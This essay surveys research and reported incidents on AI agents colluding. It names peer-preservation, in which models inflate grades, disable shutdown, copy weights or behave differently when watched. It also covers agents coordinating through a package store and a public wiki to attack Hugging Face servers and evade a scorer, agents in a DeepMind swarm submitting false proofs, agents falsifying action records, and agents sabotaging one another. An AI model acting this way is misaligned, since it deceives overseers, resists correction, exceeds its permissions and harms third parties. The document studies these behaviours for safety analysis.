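In Shi and colleagues' game, an agent lost points nearly every time it followed the rule, because the rule required a log that nobody could have sent. A human clerk in the same position might also start accepting summaries. On this view, the experiment shows what happens when a supervisor writes an impossible rule and rewards people for breaking it, and provides little evidence about whether AI agents tend to collude.

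Two of Cahyono's results support the objection. Fifteen pairs of each model played ten episodes without any reward, and none colluded. Cahyono also told already colluding pairs that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faults in one agent's work. The other agent accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The agents could still check properly, and did so as soon as they could follow the rule.

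However, the game's design does not fully explain the collusion. Gemma 4 31B faced almost the same incentive as the other models but colluded in only 14% of episodes. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward for relying on evidence rather than for guessing correctly, then returned it to the original game. Its collusion rate fell from 65% to 1%, even though the game still marked most of its rejections as wrong.

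Agents also keep colluding once obeying the rules no longer means giving up a reward. When Cahyono told pairs that the reward had ended, they still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. Wiping both agents' memories at the same point ended the collusion in every pair. Keeping a summary-based habit with nothing left to gain is harder to excuse than adopting it under pressure.

Most useful rules also impose some burden on those who obey them. A noise cap would be unnecessary if delivery companies lost nothing by complying. The game is unusual in that no agent could meet the condition for accepting, so its rates should not be applied to rules that machines can satisfy with some sacrifice.

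When the researchers rewarded agents simply for accepting, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero, Rzeczpospolita reports. If the agents had only wanted points, this reward should have made them collude more. According to the newspaper, they broke the rule only when they could justify doing so as a way to judge the work accurately. That fits their private notes, where they often argue that a summary is good enough evidence, but the result is for one model. If it holds more widely, agents would be most likely to break a rule when breaking it seems to serve the rule's purpose.

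### Conformity

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) studies agreement among AI agents that get no reward for agreeing. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, chosen at random. A program then picks one agent at a time, shows it the others' current choices and asks it to choose again. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody tells them to agree.

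Let N be the number of agents and m the lead of the first option, which is the number of agents that favour it minus the number that favour the second, divided by N. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is roughly

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it follows the majority.

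If 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, m is 0.2. With β = 0.5, the next agent chooses that option with a probability of 55%, which is less than the 60% who already favour it, so the majority tends to shrink. With β = 3, the probability is 77% and the majority tends to grow. The turning point is β = 1, where the probability of choosing an option roughly matches the share of agents who already favour it. Complete agreement requires a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Between 1 and that value, one option keeps a lead, but there are always some agents who favour the other.

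Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. The formula fitted all the models in the preprint except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority. In groups of 50, agents built on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those built on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

For most models β falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely above a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest group they tested. The ten models in the published study, all from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, are now old. The limit rose steeply with a model's language ability, so newer models may well agree in much larger groups.

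The reason for the limit is less clear. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements and attributed the limit to perception. A model can recognise a three-to-one majority in a list of any length, but it gets worse at recognising a slight majority as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, which suggests that the question put to the agents also matters. If perception is the cause, an operator could unintentionally raise the limit by displaying the totals.

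Acting together requires much more than agreeing on a meaningless option, a task that ends once every agent has named the same one. Eleven delivery robots trying to hide their noise from the city would have to send different figures that add up to a believable total, adjust them when a robot joined, and notice when one dropped out. They would also have to disobey an instruction to report truthfully. The agents in the experiment did not divide work, had no memory, lost nothing by choosing either option, and had no rule favouring one. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show a basic ingredient, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

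De Marzo also warned that individually well-behaved agents could settle into a harmful state through conformity alone. This is plausible, since an honest robot that could see other robots' noise reports might start to copy them even if most were too low. But De Marzo's experiment did not test whether a majority could lead agents to break a rule, and Cahyono's replacement agents weakly suggest the opposite. They never copied their colluding partner while there was no reward, and the GPT-6-Luna and Gemini colluders accepted less often with a rule-following newcomer than with their old partner. However, each agent had only one partner, so these results don't show how ten colluders would affect one honest agent.

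### Models that protect other models

In the experiments described so far, agents could earn something or go along with other agents. Potter and colleagues (2026), at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, removed both influences in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. Kahn (2026) describes their scenarios in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. A model works for a fictional company and has to grade another model or manage the server that holds the other model's files. If it does the job properly, the company will shut the other model down. The model learns this from documents in its working environment, and nobody asks it to prevent the shutdown.

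All seven models in the first version of the study interfered at least some of the time, and the conference version reports the same for eight models. They raised the other model's grades above the threshold for shutdown, changed settings to disable the shutdown mechanism, or copied the other model's weights (the numbers that make it up) to another server. Some graded accurately when they appeared to be under observation and interfered when they did not. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials in which it had previously worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process.

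Models also protected partners they had a bad history of working with, but much less often than trusted ones. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. Shortly before, Google DeepMind had found that models rarely sabotage their own shutdown unless the prompt stresses how important their goal is. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. When the team ran a scenario in two software tools that companies use to build agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights there too.

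Critics suspect that the set-up produced the result, because a model may recognise an artificial scenario and play the part it suggests. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, a blog post, relays this criticism from Axios and quotes Yujin Potter's reply that the team never claimed the models have a genuine motive to preserve their peers. The researchers list role play, patterns in the training text and an overextended idea of harm as other possible explanations. Real software tools make the setting more realistic but do not rule out role play, since the company and its documents are still fictional.

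A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the main findings for five of the models. It also found, in a new comparison, that the models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as an AI agent that might be shut down. This counts against any special loyalty among machines, since a general reluctance to harm whoever is being assessed would explain both cases.

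The model under threat did nothing in these scenarios, so there was no coordination and, strictly speaking, no collusion. But a supervisor who relies on one machine to report another's faults still gets a false report. If two robots inspect each other and both are lenient, the result looks the same as if they had agreed to cover up each other's faults, even if neither takes the other's behaviour into account.

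### Can designers prevent collusion by making machines different?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people can readily avoid collusion among systems that answer questions and have no projects of their own, even if those systems are far more capable than people. Someone who doubts one system's answer can ask others to check it. If the systems differ in design, information and incentives, they will struggle to find a common plan and to trust each other to follow it, and each may gain by exposing the rest. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay that adapts the argument, examines what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested system.

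In the earlier condition, separate information lowers ρ, a reward for exposing errors raises D, and single questions without memory push δ towards zero. All three make collusion harder to sustain. Keppo and colleagues tested several such differences in their simulated market.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents with the same model | 22% |
| One patient agent and one with δ = 0 | 10% |
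| One agent with the rival's past prices and one without | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Larger and smaller language models, both patient | 21% |
| Three, four and five patient agents | 36%, 11% and 3% |

Mixing different designs can prevent collusion if the designs differ enough. The language models and Q-learning programs never settled into stable collusion with each other, apparently because the programs could not interpret the language models' price signals. But larger and smaller language models colluded almost as well as identical ones, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Cahyono found something similar when one colluding model was replaced with a model from another maker while the reward continued. Collusion returned within five episodes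 in 69 of 90 runs, and least often between GPT-6-Luna and Gemini (13 of 30). Buying robots' software from different companies may therefore do little to prevent collusion if all of it relies on language models that draw similar conclusions from similar feedback.

Separate information had a stronger effect in the market, and deleting the agents' memory stopped collusion in the checking game. The deletion has to be thorough, because when Cahyono removed only one part of the memory at a time, such as past messages or private notes, collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and part. Luo and colleagues point out that thorough deletion also removes what makes an agent useful over a long job. Robots that share a noise cap need some of each other's figures to comply with it, so they can't keep all their information separate.

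The evidence on incentives is mixed. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one roughly halved the excess price, although in theory one short-sighted partner should have ended the collusion. The training by Luo and colleagues worked much better, even when only one agent in a pair had received it. Both agents in these mixed pairs accepted without a log in 8.5% of episodes, compared with 65% for two untrained agents. A reviewer with the right incentives can therefore block collusion by itself. But Cahyono's pairs kept colluding after their reward had stopped, so the incentives need to be right from the start.

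Peer protection is the most awkward result for Drexler's argument. He assumes that a system colludes because it expects to gain, but the models that disabled shutdowns had been offered nothing, so there was no incentive to remove by changing the payoffs. His proposal to ask several different systems would help only if some of them lacked this tendency, and every model that Potter and colleagues tested had it to some degree.

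Critics of Drexler's argument also object on general grounds that if twenty systems far more capable than people would all do better by cooperating, people should not count on having prevented this by design. These critics accept that one member would defect in some possible groups, so they do not prove that collusion is certain. A more sympathetic reply is that Drexler's argument holds for large, carefully designed groups, but that two very capable systems in an open-ended contest would probably collude. The market results fit this reply on group size, since two sellers managed to collude and five failed. They do not test the claim about much more capable systems, because the agents were small models in a simple market.

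Drexler's three differences are good design advice, but "readily" is too strong. The easiest difference to introduce, buying from another maker, had the least effect, and the more effective ones made the machines less useful or required special training. A street has hardly any of the protection he describes if its two robot operators both use language models, keep a memory of every night and share a noise price.

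## Cases in which AI agents coordinated without permission

The strongest cases of AI agents coordinating without permission involve software, not robots. Researchers designed most of the experiments described earlier to test whether agents would collude. In 2026, agents also coordinated in tests and training runs that companies had set up for other purposes, and in one case the agents broke into another company's servers.

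### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them began leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 13 July the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

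The timeline combines METR's account with the technical report that OpenAI published on the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes in the package store |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, and they let the test continue |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' traffic brings the store down, and OpenAI replaces it, which erases the notes |
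| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | An agent starts the main message board |
| 10 July | Agents gain limited access to Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents switch to the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, including all the main coordinators, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

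By the end, the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. Of the 533 that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. But even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would be 6% of the total and the 700 attackers would be 3.5%.

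The agents on the board were also far from a random sample. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and many of those are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, these tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Most of the agents that found the board were therefore stuck and already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% figure is weak evidence of how an agent with a solvable task would have behaved.

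METR and OpenAI give different motives for the agents' attack on another company. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn about the program that would score them. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked the company to get around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

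METR used an AI model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined. Of these agents, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most mentioned both. Learning about the scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30. If METR is right, removing the stored solutions would not have been enough, because the agents would still have had a reason to search anything that might reveal how the scorer worked.

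### How the agents organised themselves

One agent on the board acted as a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Agents also set up mailboxes and agreed on words for pausing or blocking an action. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The conventions didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

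Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others by running experiments that could crash their run or end it early, in some cases after other agents had pressed them to. OpenAI had told each agent to pass its own test, and nobody had told any of them to give up that chance so that hundreds of others could cheat on theirs. The group was therefore pursuing an aim its operators had not set, which made it a machine coalition for several days, and a much clearer one than any group of robots described so far.

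There are two reasons for caution. Many of the volunteers already expected to fail, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained the main model to work with other agents, so it may have accepted assignments readily out of a habit that carried over from training to the wrong setting. OpenAI found that, in rare cases during training, agents improvised ways to communicate even when the official tool was switched off, and that training reinforced this behaviour.

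Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, and the agent that proposed the email dropped the idea. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. Some saw no easy way to do it, and others thought it wasn't their job.

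METR's account of the agents' motives and reasoning is less certain than its counts. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

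### Safeguards and warning signs

Anderson's blog post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, states that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring systems during the tests. OpenAI specifies that the agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, the products' standing instructions, or the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. A separate security monitor was working and raised the alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to test agents that were using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

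After the attack, OpenAI tested how much the missing safeguards mattered. In preliminary experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that customers' versions use. If further experiments confirm this result, the attack is weak evidence of how the same models behave for customers. But a company can't measure a model's full abilities without removing some safeguards, so later tests will have similar conditions.

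OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. One of the investigators disagrees and calls it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

A second message board is evidence that the episode was not an outlier. In September 2026 Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and Larsen announced that they had found one on a public wiki (Willison, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages there over six weeks under 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents chose their own names, so the number of agents may differ. They were supposed to look up information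 on the web, not write anything there, but they exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident, but *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

Anderson describes a similar case involving another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. When the UK AI Security Institute tested it, copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Unauthorised communication evidently did not require a rare combination of conditions, though the break-in at Hugging Face may have.

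### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, records how cheating spread from start to finish through a group of 100 agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, some simple and others still unsolved by mathematicians. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a bulletin board, message each other and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that an automatic grader accepted. In his newsletter *Import AI 472*, Anthropic co-founder Clark quotes the agents' instructions, which forbade cheating and warned that offenders would get no credit.

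The researchers wanted to see how a group of agents collaborates, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent, stuck on a problem, discovered that the grader accepted proofs that proved nothing. The system added these false proofs to the agents' library like any others, and agents looking there for good techniques found the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

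Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine did so without hesitation, and five refused at first but then gave in. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed. Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, almost two thirds objected rather than using it.

The rules of the exercise put pressure on the honest agents because each problem went permanently to whoever submitted an accepted proof first. An agent could work on a real proof for a long time and then lose the problem to a false one. The agents that gave in could also see that nobody had punished those that submitted false proofs, and one wrote that the warning now looked like a bluff.

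One objecting agent checked the library and told three others that the proofs were worthless. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, warned everyone on the board, reported the flaw and quit. Some stopped work in protest, asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheaters, or proposed repairs to the grader. None of this had any effect, because nobody read the complaints until the run was over. The agents could not challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Even an attentive organiser would have had less than half an hour to act.

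In DeepMind's experiment 24 agents objected, while METR reports a single outright refusal among the agents at Hugging Face. DeepMind gave every agent access to the library, whereas OpenAI's agents mostly found their board when they were already trying to cheat. OpenAI had trained its main model to persist and to work with other agents. DeepMind's agents had a channel for complaints, even if nobody was reading it, while some of OpenAI's agents saw no way to report anything. The two cases don't show which of these differences mattered most. According to The Next Web, the behaviour recurred in independent runs of DeepMind's experiment, but all the agents in the run it describes used the same model.

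### Agents that get in each other's way

Agents are often much worse at working together than the message board suggests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which Anthropic's models worked as equals and got poor results.

In one experiment, groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. Groups of 80 running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but combined few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided such conflicts by rarely working on each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

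Another experiment tested whether agents could combine what each of them knew. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. All four agents knew facts that favoured the wrong option, while the facts that settled the matter were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. In Halpern and Moses' terms, the groups that chose wrongly had distributed knowledge of the right answer and failed to use it. Robots that exchange noise figures for a street could have the same problem if a language model interprets the figures, but not if a program adds them up.

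Agents also sabotaged each other when their instructions conflicted. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's processes, locked each other out and planted malicious code, some of it disguised as another agent's work.

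The outcome depended strongly on the model. Across 120 runs with each model, most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or were never resolved, while 98% of those between Mythos 5 agents ended in a truce. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out before making peace. Users would not always have wanted a truce. In several runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users.

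These failures are compatible with the attack on Hugging Face. Building a game requires many pieces that fit together, but most of the agents that joined the attack only had to copy a technique another agent had posted. They also had similar problems to solve and few reasons to fight over the result. Even so, METR found agents overwriting each other's work and acting on bad predictions. METR thinks the group reached some results a lone agent could not have, but found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall.

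Anthropic compared cooperating and independent agents more directly by having both search for security flaws. The cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the cooperating group also did more work and searched more widely. In the parts of the code that both had searched, they used about the same amount of computation per flaw. Agents can therefore do a lot of damage together without being especially good at teamwork, if there are many of them and one agent's discovery is enough for all.

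### Do copies misbehave together?

Anderson argues that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, other copies are likely to follow. This could happen because the copies are alike and respond in the same way, or because they influence each other. The honking Waymo cars were alike in that they all followed the same rule.

Anthropic's experiments support the first explanation. In one, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In another, agents that shared a system with limited capacity all tried to get ahead by sending requests as fast as they could. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

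Some evidence also suggests that the agents influenced each other. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack on Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that a technique worked. Some agents also wrote that they should continue because the others were doing it. But the technique made the attack easier for agents that were already willing, so the rise doesn't prove that the messages made more agents willing to join. Anderson acknowledges that it is unclear how strong the influence was, because the agents on the board were already misbehaving to some degree.

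In DeepMind's experiment, all 100 agents ran on the same model and had the same ban on cheating, but of those that learnt of the trick, 14 used it and 24 objected. The agents had different personas and saw different messages and proofs, which may have been enough to divide them. An operator should still expect copies to fail together more often than unrelated systems would, but can't assume that they will all fail or that they will all behave well.

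A better test would give many copies the same impossible task and let only half of them see messages from agents that had cheated. The difference in cheating between the halves would measure the messages' influence, and the half without messages would show how much the copies cheat on their own.

### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson also predicts that groups of misbehaving agents will tend towards more ambitious goals than their members started with. The evidence only partly supports each of the three steps in the argument.

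| Step | What agents have done | What remains a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Formation: an ambitious goal needs more resources, so agents that have one look for partners | Agents with impossible tasks looked for help | Future groups will form around ambitious goals |
| Drift: inside a group, the more ambitious goals spread further | The group at Hugging Face kept its goal of cheating on a test | Ambitious goals will spread more readily than modest ones |
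| Selection: shutdowns leave the most persistent groups | New agents built another board within days of OpenAI erasing the old one | The surviving groups will be more secretive and more ambitious |

The agents that looked for help in these cases were stuck, which is different from being ambitious. In May, one agent wrote a note to others because it needed a file of protein data that it couldn't reach. Anderson replies that more capable agents will get stuck only on more ambitious goals. That is plausible when a task is merely hard, but a missing file or a broken test can stop any agent, however capable it is and however modest its goal.

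Anderson concedes that the group at Hugging Face did not drift towards a larger goal. But its methods became more drastic. Within three days the agents went from asking each other for ideas to breaking into another company's servers. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR examined, 66 showed an interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login details. A group with a modest goal can therefore do serious harm if it does not limit how it pursues that goal.

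Selection has the weakest support. The agent that started the new board on 8 July was unaware of another board that agents had set up a few hours earlier, so it was hardly continuing the work of a surviving group. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained the main model during the weeks when agents were using the package store to communicate, so the habit survived in the model. The group was also fragile. When many agents stopped on 12 July, it lost its eleven most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply.

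The agents' files remained after the group was gone, so agents that had never been in contact with the group could continue its work. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the package store.

### What carries over to robots

If robots consult a shared record before they act, a bad idea could spread through it to the language models that plan for them, as the false proofs spread through DeepMind's library. Suppose that a delivery company's robots have parcels for a building with a locked gate. One robot's software discovers that the control centre accepts a delivery as complete if the robot stops within ten metres of the door, and notes this in the record. Within minutes, the other robots could be leaving parcels at locked gates all over the city without ever having met, and the control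 centre would record an unusually high number of completed deliveries.

Physical limits matter more when robots have to do something together in one place. A delivery robot travelling at 5 miles an hour covers a little over 2 miles in the 27 minutes that DeepMind's agents needed to finish off 34 problems. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents could switch to a new target within hours because they didn't have to travel, while hundreds of robots would have to drive there on limited batteries, through traffic and in public view. OpenAI could also launch tens of thousands of agents in a few days, whereas somebody has to build each additional robot.

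Robots also depend on people for repairs. Suppose 1,000 robots can charge themselves, but each breaks down on average once in 100 hours of use. If people stopped repairing them, about 790 would still be working after a day of continuous use and about 190 after a week. A group of robots could not keep operating for long against its operators' wishes unless it controlled chargers, spare parts and machines that can do repairs.

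These limits give less protection against harm that doesn't require robots to gather or keep going. The driverless taxis in Wuhan blocked a ring road by stopping where they were. A robot can send a false noise report from anywhere in the street, using almost no power. Some physical harm is also permanent, whereas OpenAI could rebuild the servers that its agents had compromised.

The danger also depends on how much of the robot the language model controls. If the model only chooses errands, and a simpler program that it can't change limits the speed and brakes for pedestrians, a bad suggestion from another robot might send the machine to the wrong street but should not make it hit anyone. OpenAI's agents did interfere with the systems around them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only in small trials meant to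 fool the automatic scorer. A brake on separate hardware, with no connection through which the model could alter it, would be harder to defeat.

Agents without bodies could also gain control of a robot fleet from outside. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can take over parts of another company's servers when they expect to find something useful there, and a robot fleet's control centre and update system also run on servers. If agents took over those servers, the robots would carry out false commands like any others. An inspector who examined only the robots might find nothing wrong.

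## What Skynet and similar stories assume, compared with real machines

Writers imagined machines seizing weapons, robots or whole economies long before robot fleets existed. The most famous of these machines is Skynet, the defence system in *The Terminator* (1984) that starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. The table compares *The Terminator* with four other stories, and only some of the five describe a coalition of machines.

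| Story | How the machines are connected | Rule or order | What turns them against people | Coalition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels | One system controls the weapons and robots | Defend the United States | Its operators try to switch it off | No, closer to one mind with many bodies |
| *Colossus* (novel 1966, film 1970) | Two rival defence computers open a link | Defend their countries against nuclear attack | Their governments cut the link | Yes, until the two merge |
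| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | One distant brain runs every robot | Serve people and guard them from harm | Nothing, since they only carry out the order in full | No |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Four regional computers use each other's results | Do no harm to people | Some people want to get rid of them | Probably |
| *Robots and Empire* (1985) | Two robots confer in private | Do no harm to people | They start to put humanity above individuals | Yes |

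### One mind with many bodies

In the first two *Terminator* films, the United States gives Skynet control of strategic defence after bombers with computers from the same maker achieve a perfect record. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It responds by firing nuclear missiles at Russia because it predicts that Russia will fire back at the United States. Afterwards it builds an army of robots.

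The robots in that army, the Terminators, can carry out a mission alone, but they don't choose their side. Skynet never has to persuade another machine to join it. In the third film, its software has spread across thousands of servers and no longer has a central computer that anyone could destroy, but it is still one program with one aim.

Jack Williamson made the same arrangement explicit in his story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science-Fiction, 1947). One of its small black robots, called humanoids, tells a robot dealer that "We are all one, really" and that each unit is only a limb of a great brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over driving because it is too dangerous for people. Eventually they forbid anything risky and operate on the brains of people who resist.

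The humanoids need no weapons to get this far. They offer every household a free trial and ask owners to sign over their property in return for service. They deposit so much money at the local bank that it stops lending to the dealer they are putting out of business. Unlike Skynet, which turns against its operators, the humanoids do what their maker ordered. The fault lies in the order, which sets no limit on protection.

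### Separate machines that join forces

In the film of *Colossus*, an American defence computer called Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree. The computers begin with simple multiplication and are soon exchanging messages that nobody else can read. When the governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other country, and the governments hurriedly restore the connection. The two are now a machine coalition, because they act together to keep a link that neither government told them to defend. They later merge and announce that they control the world.

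In *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) imagined a much quieter takeover. In "The Evitable Conflict", four computers called Machines run the world economy, one for each region. They obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. Then small errors appear. A steel company produces too much, a canal falls two months behind, and a mercury mine's output drops. The world's leader, Stephen Byerley, notices that people involved in these failures belong to a society that opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring instructions from the Machines to discredit the Machines.

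Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, draws the opposite conclusion from the same pattern. She argues that the Machines serve humanity as a whole, so they apply the First Law to humanity instead of to each person. Because losing the Machines would damage the economy and harm humanity, they protect themselves by arranging small failures that remove their opponents from influential positions. Disobedience doesn't help the opponents, because the Machines predict it and adjust their instructions to compensate.

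Calvin admits that this is a guess, and the story shows no agreement among the Machines. They could arrive at the same policy separately, because all four follow the same law and each uses the others' results as data. Byerley would have as much trouble telling a common cause from coordination as the city did with the robots that passed its lamp post one at a time.

In *Robots and Empire*, a later Asimov novel, two robots, Daneel and Giskard, work out a law that puts humanity above any individual. Giskard is secretly telepathic, and Daneel keeps the secret. They alter a man's mind to stop him from destroying Earth's population. Giskard then lets the man's accomplice make Earth radioactive slowly, because he judges that humanity will be better off if it has to settle other planets. Breaking the First Law for such an uncertain benefit destroys Giskard's brain. The critic David Langford objected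 that the new law amounts to saying that the end justifies the means, and that Asimov didn't seem worried by this.

### How the assumptions compare with the evidence

**Central command.** Skynet's central command is fairly realistic, because real fleets often have a control centre. But each centre belongs to one operator, and a failure like the one in Wuhan leaves the machines unusable as an army. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no commander at first, though they came to depend on a few coordinators.

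Skynet's machines all share its aim of surviving and exterminating people. The agents at Hugging Face did share an aim their operators had not set, but it was to cheat on a test. Anthropic's experiments showed that copies of a model don't automatically side with each other. None of this behaviour requires self-awareness, which the films treat as the turning point.

The stories are closer to a serious argument when their machines resist shutdown. Asimov's Machines protect themselves because they can't look after humanity if someone removes them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro generalised this reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, unless its designers counteract this. In the peer-preservation tests, language models disabled shutdown mechanisms, though only in scenarios set at fictional companies.

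**Weapons.** In the story, the government gives Skynet control of the missiles, so this assumption is about policy as much as technology. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no inspections, so it is little more than a statement of intent. Armed drones are a more immediate concern because armies already have them in large numbers.

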